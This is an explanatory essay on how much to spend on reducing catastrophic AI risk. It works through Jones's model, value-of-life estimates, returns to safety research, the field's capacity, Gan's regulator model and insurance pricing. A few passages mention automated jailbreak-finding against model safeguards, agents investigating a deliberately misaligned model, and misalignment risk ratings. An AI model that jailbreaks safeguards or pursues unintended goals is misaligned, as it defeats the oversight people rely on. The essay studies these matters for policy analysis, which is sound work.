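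Jones's model adds the effect of the spending. A typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk, and consumes the remainder, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of the period a catastrophe kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*.

The first term is wellbeing from consumption now. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, which only survivors enjoy, and *β* discounts it because it comes later.

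One more dollar of safety spending costs the person *u*′(*c*), the wellbeing that the dollar would have bought. In return it lowers the probability of death a little, which is worth −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*. At the best budget the two are equal:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*.

This is the first-order condition. The person would gain by spending more on safety if the left side were smaller, and by spending less if it were larger.

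To turn the condition into a share of income, Jones multiplies both sides by *x* and divides by *u*′(*c*)*c*. Let *s* = *x*/*y* be the share of income that goes to safety, so that *x*/*c* = *s*/(1 − *s*). Let *η* be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Then

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ*(*x*) × *βV*/(*u*′(*c*)*c*).

The right side multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a cautious number on each. For effectiveness he takes 0.01, which means that spending 1% more would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. The risk is 1%. A life is worth about 180 years of consumption, because $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The product is

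0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

### The baseline and its variations

The rough sum treats effectiveness as fixed, although extra money should achieve less as spending grows. Jones therefore gives the risk a specific curve:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αNx*).

*δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, which Jones sets at 1%. *φ* is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, set at one half. *N* is the number of people paying, and *α* controls how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses *α* so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. He assumes that any catastrophe would happen after ten years, and he gives no weight to future generations.

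With these assumptions Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

| Assumption | Best budget, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
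| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 |
| Catastrophe after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Catastrophe after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

The best budget is lower than the baseline when safety spending does little to reduce risk, because the benefit doesn't justify spending as much. It is also lower when spending is very effective, because a smaller sum removes most of the risk.

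Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. These results depend on the ranges. Jones drew the initial risk uniformly from 0 to 2%, so only about 5% of runs had a risk below 0.1%, and the view that the danger is tiny hardly affects the average. When Jones raised the top of the range to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

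The abstract of the published chapter, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, has the same numbers as the March 2025 working paper. Only Jones's time frame for the risk has widened, from the next decade to the next "decade or two". In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) also reports an average slightly above 8% and zero in about a third of runs.

The zeros arise when even the first dollar of safety spending achieves less than it costs. Jones reduces this to a short test, under which the best budget is zero if

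*ξT* × WTP < 1.

*ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* is the number of years before the catastrophe. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. To calculate WTP, Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption instead of 180, because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and the benefit is discounted. In the baseline, WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, and the test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. With an initial risk of 0.1%, the test gives 0.3, so someone in the camp with the lowest risk estimates could accept Jones's whole model and still spend nothing.

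### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

Jones's percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending the supposedly optimal 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, or about a quarter of the cost. Even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years of GDP on Jones's figures.

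The model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of cost when it weighs that spending against the benefit. Counting all ten years of cost is equivalent to dividing the value of life by ten. The best budget is then zero when *ξ* × WTP < 1. In the baseline, *ξ* × WTP is 0.3 after this correction, so the best budget for a 1% risk is zero.

With that correction, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk reaches about 2.4%. A risk of 5% justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a risk of 10% justifies 15.8%, the figure Jones gives for a risk of 1%. Most of the simulation runs would also justify no spending. The rough calculation needs a similar adjustment because it gives a total of $1,000 per person for the whole period, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or about 0.18% a year over a decade.

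The corrected figure of zero is weak evidence against safety spending, because Jones's curve rests on a pessimistic assumption about what the first dollars achieve. On that curve, $50 billion would remove less than a thousandth of the risk, compared with a tenth in the worked case. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, and the choice between them affects the budget more than any other number in the model.

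Jones has also defended a much smaller budget of $100 billion, a third of 1% of US GDP. Jones called this spending straightforward to justify in slides from August 2025 and repeated the figure in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). This claim holds up better. If extinction would kill 340 million Americans and each life is worth $10 million, then $100 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points. For someone who estimates the risk at 1%, that is about 1/340 of the risk.

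### From a share of GDP to a share of AI spending

According to Gilson, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, estimates that AI investment is also about 1% of GDP, which probably includes data centres as well as research. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would therefore be about sixteen times US investment in AI. The rough calculation of 1.8% of GDP would be nearly twice that investment, but the correction for time reduces it to 18% of AI investment. Jones's $100 billion would be about a third of AI investment.

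This method can produce a safety budget larger than 100% of development spending. It calculates an amount of money from how many lives are at risk and how much the money would protect them, regardless of what AI companies spend. If their research budgets doubled and the danger stayed the same, the right amount of safety spending would not change, but its share of development spending would halve. People who ask only what share of development spending should go to safety are assuming that the right amount is no larger than the development budget.

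When the budget isn't large enough, dividing it differently cannot solve the problem. More money could come from outside, and Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. Developers could also build dangerous systems more slowly, but Jones's model leaves out this option because it takes AI development as given. In earlier work, Jones asked whether to develop AI at all if it would raise growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone. People with little aversion to risk would accept a 33% chance, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less. Lashkari doubts that how much to spend on safety can be decided separately from whether to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. For example, a laboratory that moved its whole capability budget to safety research would be pausing development.

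### Whether small risks tell us the value of mass death

All these calculations multiply the number of deaths by $10 million, a price based on small risks to individuals, not on threats to whole populations. Martin and Pindyck point out that the results may not make sense. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, which is about 110 years of US GDP and more than any country could pay. Most people couldn't pay $10 million to escape certain death either. Martin and Pindyck cite an estimate that they would pay about $447,000, because they can't pay more than they have.

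Martin and Pindyck still use the value of a statistical life for pandemics, arguing that even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying. This argument works well for the worked case, where a 10% chance of ten million deaths gives each of 8 billion people a risk of about 1 in 8,000, close to the 1 in 10,000 that economists often ask about. It works less well for Jones, who considers a 1% risk of death, a hundred times larger than 1 in 10,000.

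Extinction raises a further doubt, which Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests against government spending on asteroid defence. Chevalier estimates that American planetary defence has halved the yearly risk of an asteroid devastating the United States, from about 2.4 in a million to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. For a population of 340 million, this spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person with 30 years left to live.

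If the right value in the worked case were $0.75 million, the loss would fall to $7.5 trillion and the break-even probabilities would rise to 6.7%, 10% and 17%. The lowest and middle camps would spend nothing. The highest camp would be indifferent between spending 5% and 20%, because either would have a net benefit of $25 billion.

However, low spending on asteroids is poor evidence that people place a low value on preventing extinction. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that the public may be bad at judging whether spending on a very unlikely event is adequate, and that countries may leave the job to one another because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Both problems would also affect AI, and would explain why governments spend too little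 without showing that the value of life in the calculation is too high. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly more.

Adding up individual deaths could also underestimate the loss. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and a catastrophe can be grave without killing anyone. Lashkari's examples are mass unemployment and the concentration of political power, neither of which has a standard price.

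### When the expected loss has no limit

A budget based on expected losses is also hard to calculate when losses have no natural maximum. The economist Martin Weitzman described this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with a result he called the dismal theorem. Under common assumptions about wellbeing, an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer. Suppose that each halving of consumption makes it four times as valuable. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, each adds twice as much as the last to the expected value of a dollar, and the total is infinite. If each is only a tenth as likely as the one before, the additions shrink and the total is finite.

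A probability distribution has a fat tail if outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that ignorance itself can produce fat tails, because a few observations cannot rule out an extreme climate response to carbon dioxide. His argument implies that society should give up an almost unlimited amount of present consumption to have slightly more in the worst outcomes. He did not mean this as a spending plan, but concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on how the analyst limits the worst case, about which there is almost no evidence.

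William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He showed that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm from falling consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works. Nordhaus also objected that people who accepted the theorem would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of extinction, which is not how societies behave.

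The calculations for AI give finite results because each limits the possible loss. In Jones's calculation, a typical person can lose at most the value of their remaining life. Martin and Pindyck treat a death as equivalent to an 88% fall in one person's consumption, if a statistical life is worth seven times lifetime consumption and people are moderately averse to risk. The worked case fixes the loss at $100 trillion. Nordhaus's reply supports a limit but does not establish how high it should be, and doubling the limit would halve every break-even probability. Weitzman's warning therefore still applies to anyone who thinks the worst AI catastrophe would be far worse than the calculations assume.

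### Several catastrophes at once

Governments also have pandemics, nuclear war and climate change to worry about. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why doing a separate calculation for each risk and funding everything that passes can fail when the sums are large.

In the simplest example, people consume one unit today and would consume one unit later. Two catastrophes will happen in between unless society prevents them, and each would halve later consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and later. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods, so a number closer to zero is better.

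| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project costs 35% of consumption and is worth doing when considered alone, because society would give up as much as 40% to prevent one catastrophe while the other remained. Yet the best choice is to prevent only one. Paying for the first project leaves society poorer, and it would then give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the second catastrophe, less than the 35% required.

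Many small projects may each be worth funding alone but not all together. If society would pay 2% of consumption to prevent any one of a large number of catastrophes, and preventing each costs 1.5%, it should prevent only about 17 of them, at the assumed degree of risk aversion. Martin and Pindyck also find that the best set need not include the project that looks best in isolation. A government would therefore have to compare combinations of projects instead of ranking them one by one.

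Calculating a separate budget for each danger ignores the fact that spending on one leaves less for the others. For AI, this matters most at budgets like 15.8% of GDP, which would leave a country with less to spend on pandemics. In the worked case, the largest budget is $33 billion a year, about a thousandth of US GDP, so the effect is negligible and the net-benefit table needs no adjustment for it.

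### The case without distant generations

Many arguments for spending heavily on extinction risks rely on longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. If trillions of people might live later, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is unsuitable for guiding a democracy because it would justify heavy taxes and deep cuts to pensions and medical care for minute reductions in risk, and voters would reject them.

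In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations count for nothing. They consider a set of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, that would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

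Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole cost comes at the start of the decade and the whole benefit at the end. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that US agencies use, cuts the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans alive today, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, would be enough to cover the cost. Under assumptions they consider more realistic (a value of life of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points), the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

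The worked case does not discount. Discounting on the same strict terms would nearly double the break-even probabilities, to about 1%, 1.5% and 2.6%. The camp with the highest risk estimate would still choose 33%, but the middle camp would drop from 20% to 5%.

Because Shulman and Thornley assess the measures as a package, good pandemic measures could make the package worth funding even if the AI measures are weak. They make a separate case for the pandemic measures, based on one estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. They can't do the same for AI because there has been no comparable AI disaster. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. At the same strict values, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. To justify the spending, someone who put the chance of such a catastrophe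 at only 0.1% would have to believe that $10 billion could remove 1.5% of that risk.

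## Estimating how much risk safety spending removes

Halving the fraction of the risk that safety spending removes (its effectiveness) cuts the expected benefit as much as halving the probability of catastrophe. In the worked case, the middle camp preferred a 20% safety share, with a net benefit of $100 billion. If every option removed half as much risk, the 5% share would break even, the 20% share would lose $50 billion, and the 33% share would lose $130 billion. No option would then be better than spending nothing, even though the camp's view of the danger had not changed. The highest camp would stop spending only if effectiveness fell below a twentieth of the assumed figures. The lowest camp would start spending only if the first $50 billion removed more than half of the risk.

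Assumptions about effectiveness differ even more. The worked case and Jones's curve are over a hundredfold apart on what the first $50 billion achieves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. In other fields, economists compare inputs such as research dollars with outputs such as patents or productivity (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024). Safety research has no accepted measure of output, since a count of papers does not show how far the risk fell. Even a developer with full access to its own models tends to give its estimates in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "likely to be mitigated", and harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat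 likely" to be.

### What money can remove, and how fast

The effectiveness of safety spending depends on how much of the risk unlimited money could remove and how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. People often treat these as the same thing. Suppose one research programme could eventually remove 90% of a risk but needs $1 trillion to get halfway there, while another can never remove more than 10% but gets halfway with $10 billion. After $10 billion each, the first has removed 0.6% of the risk and the second 5%. After $1 trillion each, the first has removed 45% and the second 10%. Results from small budgets are therefore poor evidence of what a large one could achieve.

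Some of the risk may remain however much developers spend on safety. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that all safeguards must pass through fallible bottlenecks, which may be impossible to overcome fully with any amount of effort. Safety research also doesn't protect anyone from a developer who ignores it. Estimates of what perfect safety would be worth, such as the one in *The Economics of p(doom)*, don't account for the risk that spending can't remove.

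### Three shapes of return

The simplest curve is exponential decay, which Jones also uses. Each further sum removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left. If *φ* is again the removable part and *H* is the sum that removes half of it, spending *x* removes

*φ*(1 − 2^(−*x*/*H*)).

The worked case happens to follow this curve closely. With *φ* at 53% and *H* at $165 billion, the three budgets remove 10%, 30% and 40% of the risk, and at least 47% remains at any level of spending.

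Logarithmic returns have no such ceiling in theory, because each doubling of total spending brings the same additional benefit. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) proposes this pattern for fields made up of many different problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single solution is worth far more than the others. About as many problems then cost $10 million to $100 million as cost $100 million to $1 billion, so solving the second group brings the same benefit as solving the first for ten times the money.

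The law is only approximate. Cotton-Barratt tested it on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under the law, the rate of return after 1,000 units of work should be a fifth of the rate after 200, but it was about a quarter when researchers divided their effort equally among all unsolved problems. Cotton-Barratt cites supporting data, including drug approvals and industrial experience curves, but warns that the law can fail near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety may well be near its beginning. The law also depends on adding up the benefits of separate solutions, which may be wrong for a safeguard that fails if one problem stays open.

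In that last case, spending may achieve very little until it reaches some threshold, and a lot just beyond it. For example, a test for deception might be useless until it is reliable enough for a company to hold back a release because of it.

To compare the shapes, take a logarithmic curve on which each doubling removes another 10% of the original risk, starting from $25 billion. It gives 10%, 30% and 37% for the three budgets. Take also a threshold curve that removes only 1.5% for the first $150 billion, reaches 30% at $200 billion and then climbs slowly to 40% at $330 billion. For the middle camp, removing one percentage point of the original risk is worth $10 billion. The next $1 billion is then worth the following:

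| Already spent | Exponential | Logarithmic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $160 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| $300 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

The exponential and logarithmic curves stay within four percentage points of each other from $50 billion to $1 trillion, so even good data from that range would hardly distinguish them. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a similar case, in which a few lines of research hold most of the promise and progress is bounded but looks roughly logarithmic for a long time. The threshold curve leads to quite different advice. Under it, a cautious compromise of 5% would lose the middle camp $45 billion, while a 20% share would still gain it $100 billion.

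Someone who believes in a threshold but has no idea where it lies should expect nearly logarithmic returns. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts from complete ignorance about the scale of a problem, then accounts for the effort that has already failed. The result is a Pareto distribution, under which the next doubling of effort always has the same chance of success. That chance has to be estimated from experience with other problems. It could also be zero, because some problems have no solution and others have no plan of attack, as *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* notes.

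For many curves, the best protective budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved this for information security in 2002, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents. The limit is easy to derive for exponential decay. Let *L* be the expected loss and *k* = ln 2/*H*. The net benefit of spending *x*, *φL*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*)) − *x*, is greatest at *x* = ln(*kφL*)/*k*. Dividing that budget by the removable expected loss, *φL*, gives ln(*z*)/*z*, where *z* = *kφL*. This ratio never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%. The middle camp's removable expected loss is $530 billion, so its budget should stay below $195 billion however quickly spending reduces the risk. The limit depends on diminishing returns. If $500 billion would prevent a whole $1 trillion expected loss and any smaller sum would prevent none of it, the right budget would be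 half the expected loss.

### How much the field can absorb

All these curves assume that someone can spend the money competently. In the worked case, a 5% share is $5 billion a year, enough for 5,000 researchers at $1 million each. McAleese counted only about 600 people working in technical AI safety in 2025.

AI safety has plenty of applicants but far fewer senior researchers who can supervise them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Suppose each senior researcher trains two juniors at a time, training takes three years, and half of the juniors stay and become supervisors. The number of supervisors then doubles every three years, so a tenfold expansion takes about ten years, whatever the budget.

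Funders have a similar shortage of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from its main funding partner alone. It has a reason to stress the shortage because it is hiring, but its grantmaking has grown. For comparison, its large call for technical research in early 2025 offered about $40 million.

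Much more money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates the next wave at $40 billion a year and links it to two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, though not all of that will go to AI safety. The money could also disappear quickly. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading developers were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one person consulted thought the chance was, if anything, above 10%. If the field hires during a boom and the funding then falls, it may have to dismiss people just as they become useful.

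### When AI systems do the research

Compute can replace some of the missing people. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal in October, almost three months early. The comparison covered only safeguards against biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

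In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description, so a description scores well only if it carries real information. AI agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than the baselines did.

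If such work scales, the supervision limit matters less and the next billion dollars buys more than we would expect from the number of staff. It will probably scale unevenly. A jailbreak either works or it doesn't, so a machine can check thousands of attempts. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a model would behave well in a situation it has never encountered, so people would still have to judge the AI's research on that question.

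### Research programmes that changed course

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, shows how hard it is to forecast the returns to one line of research. Anthropic's team long tried to explain fully how its models work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. It did so partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals fewer problems, and because the company needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already occurred. Full explanations had also proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

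In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread early evidence and that the outlook for understanding networks in detail may be far better than feared. This casts doubt on the conclusion that the older programme had low returns. Wu, in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, gives a reason to expect such reversals. A failed attempt can mean that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. Researchers can't tell which, so their best strategy alternates between new approaches and ones they had abandoned. An effectiveness estimate based on a single research programme may therefore be out of date within a year. An estimate that covers a whole portfolio is less exposed to this, but it should include some abandoned work in the normal cost.

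### Safety work that also raises capability

Some safety research makes models more useful, which speeds up the arrival of more dangerous ones. If the work removes a fraction *E* of the risk but raises the risk by a fraction *g* through its effect on capability, (1 − *E*)(1 + *g*) of the original risk remains. In the worked case, spending 5% of the development budget on safety removes 10% of the risk. If that spending also raised the risk by 5%, 94.5% would remain, and the middle camp's gross benefit would fall from $100 billion to $55 billion, barely above the cost. The benefit would disappear if *g* were about 11%.

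*AI Safety* argues that safety measures can encourage developers to build more powerful systems, which makes the eventual failure worse. But if developers would have released the stronger model anyway, the safety work did not cause the extra danger.

The useful by-product also lowers the net cost. If better products earn back half of the $50 billion, the net cost is $25 billion, and the 5% share is again clearly worthwhile at *g* = 5%. An estimate has to include both the commercial value, which critics tend to overlook, and the added risk, which advocates tend to overlook.

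### Gan's model of unknown safety productivity

Gan treats the productivity of safety research as an unknown and asks what a regulator could still promise. The model covers the same 18 months of full-speed development as Gan's paper on compute. The danger at any moment is a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*).

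Here *h* is the danger of having an AI model of the current capability in the world, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. As *S* grows, all later hazard falls exponentially toward zero, an assumption that favours safety spending.

Extra compute speeds up learning with sharply diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. At the usual 5% share, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan based this figure on another group's judgment rather than on observation. The AI Futures Project had put the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and about 40% under strict safety rules, and Gan chose the research productivity that would produce such a fall during a year's pause.

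The regulator promises to cap the hazard at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and to limit the delay to 12 months. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months. If the true productivity of safety research is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

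Gan then looks for a policy that can. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the normal development path. Because available compute has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety research. This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, and it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing until month 30. If half of the safety knowledge becomes obsolete as models improve, the policy requires slightly more than the fitted productivity, so the changes of direction in interpretability research are directly relevant.

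A ceiling can increase the risk of catastrophe if research is unproductive, because the laboratory slows down and spends longer with dangerous models. At half the fitted productivity, the ceiling causes a 25-month delay and raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points if Gan adjusts the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk. If Gan leaves the hazards unchanged, the ceiling lowers the risk by 5.4 points but takes 33 months. The laboratory misses the deadline in both cases. Minimum compute shares for safety and customers still lower the risk by 15 points at a quarter of the fitted productivity.

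Gan also considers a case in which a fifth of safety compute advances capability. A year's pause with extra safety research then lowers the risk by 49 points instead of 55, and the ceiling raises it by 24 points instead of lowering it by about 10. In the companion paper on compute, Gan finds that fixing a safety share before anyone knows how well the research works has little downside unless the research also advances capability.

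These numbers depend on the forecasters' judgements, and a different group would have produced a different fitted productivity. The more lasting result is that a guarantee depends on the lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out, so a good average estimate is not enough.

### Eliciting an effectiveness range

Without measurements, a budget-setter has to ask people, and the order of the questions matters.

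1. Define the harm, the period, the spending that counts as safety, and the baseline. "Compared with no safety spending" and "compared with today's" are different questions.
2. Ask what part of the risk would remain with unlimited money, before asking about any particular budget.
3. Ask how much of the risk each of several budgets would remove, including one far above present spending. For each, get a low, a middle and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the truth lies below the low one and the same chance that it lies above the high one. Negative answers must be possible.
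4. Have each expert name the projects, the people and the dates behind the figures, and check them against what the field can absorb.
5. Ask separately how far the work would speed up capability, and correct for it.
6. Let the experts revise their answers as in a Delphi study, and keep the range that is left instead of forcing an agreement.

Analysts should calculate the break-even effectiveness, which is the cost divided by the expected loss, only after the experts have given their estimates. Suppose the experts say that a first step of $50 billion would remove between 1% and 25% of the risk. For the camp with the highest risk estimate, the spending breaks even if it removes 0.5% of the risk, so it is worthwhile even at the experts' lowest figure. For the middle camp, it breaks even at 5%, which is within the experts' range, so that camp's decision depends on how effective the spending would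 be.

An estimate invented to justify a budget often sits just above the break-even figure. It may rise when the cost rises, or stay proportional to spending at every scale, as if returns never diminished. Other warning signs are a single number with no range and a panel consisting only of people who would receive the money. One test is to ask the estimator which research result in the next year would lower the figure, because someone who worked backwards from the budget will seldom have an answer. An opponent of the budget who puts effectiveness at zero can likewise be asked which result would raise it.

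## Reading a safety budget from insurance prices

The price at which a company would insure against an AI catastrophe might be better evidence of the risk than another survey of experts, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses money, while an expert who does so seldom loses more than some reputation. If the insurer also charged less to developers that spent more on safety, the discount would be an estimate of what that spending is worth.

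### Building a premium

An insurer setting a premium starts from the expected loss. A fair premium equals the expected loss, so an insurer that charged it and had no other costs would break even over many years. In the worked case, the fair premium is $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion a year, depending on the camp. Each figure is a tenth of that camp's expected loss for the decade.

Insurers also need capital for years when claims are far above average, and the amount depends on whether losses happen at the same time. Suppose 10,000 businesses each buy $1 million of cover, and each has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in a given year. Claims average $100 million a year. If the businesses' losses are independent, claims will almost never exceed $140 million. If all the businesses rely on one AI model and claim only when it fails, the average is the same, but the insurer has a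 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Investors want a return for putting $10 billion at risk, and customers pay for that return through their premiums.

A further charge covers ambiguity. In surveys by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in the 1990s, professional underwriters and actuaries quoted higher premiums when experts disagreed about the probability of a loss. Finally, insurers have to pay commissions and staff. McKinsey's *How AI will reshape the economics of insurance* puts average expenses in property and casualty insurance at between 27 and 32% of premiums since 2005. The full premium is then

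premium = (expected loss + ambiguity loading + cost of capital) / (1 − expense share).

Suppose an insurer of the worked catastrophe doubles the expected loss to allow for ambiguity, holds the full $100 trillion, pays investors 5% a year for the risk, and spends 30% of its premiums on expenses. The yearly premium, in billions of dollars, would be:

| Part of the premium | Probability 0.1% | Probability 1% | Probability 10% |
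|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ambiguity loading | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of capital | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expenses | 2,151 | 2,229 | 3,000 |
| Premium | 7,171 | 7,429 | 10,000 |

Nobody would buy this policy, since even the cheapest version costs over 70 times what developers spend on research. The premium would also be a poor guide to the probability. The camps' probability estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the highest premium is only 1.4 times the lowest, because the cost of capital is the same for every camp. If investors wanted a 5.2% return instead of 5%, the premium would rise by more than the difference between the lowest camp's premium and the middle camp's.

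### What a discount for safer conduct is worth

Higher premiums can make people more careful. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe owners of commercial buildings who responded to rising premiums by fitting new roofs and making other improvements, which helped them negotiate better rates. An AI developer that paid the fair premium would likewise keep raising its safety share as long as each step saved more in premiums than it cost. In the worked case, in billions of dollars a year:

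| Change in safety share | Extra cost | Saving at 0.1% | Saving at 1% | Saving at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 5 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 to 20% | 15 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 20 to 33% | 13 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

A 20% share costs $20 billion a year and cuts the premium by $3 billion, $30 billion or $300 billion. Developers would therefore choose 0%, 20% or 33%, depending on which camp the insurer agreed with. Cost-benefit analysis gave the same answers, because the fair premium is the expected loss. Insurance leaves the probability in dispute, but it makes someone with money at stake choose a figure, and it makes the developer pay for a loss that would otherwise fall on the public.

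Real discounts would be harder to interpret because the loadings inflate them. For the middle camp, raising the safety share from 20% to 33% costs $13 billion but lowers the fair premium by only $10 billion. The same step lowers the full premium, which includes the ambiguity loading and expenses, by $29 billion, so the developer would take it. Anyone inferring a safety budget from the discount would first have to remove the loadings, which insurers do not usually publish.

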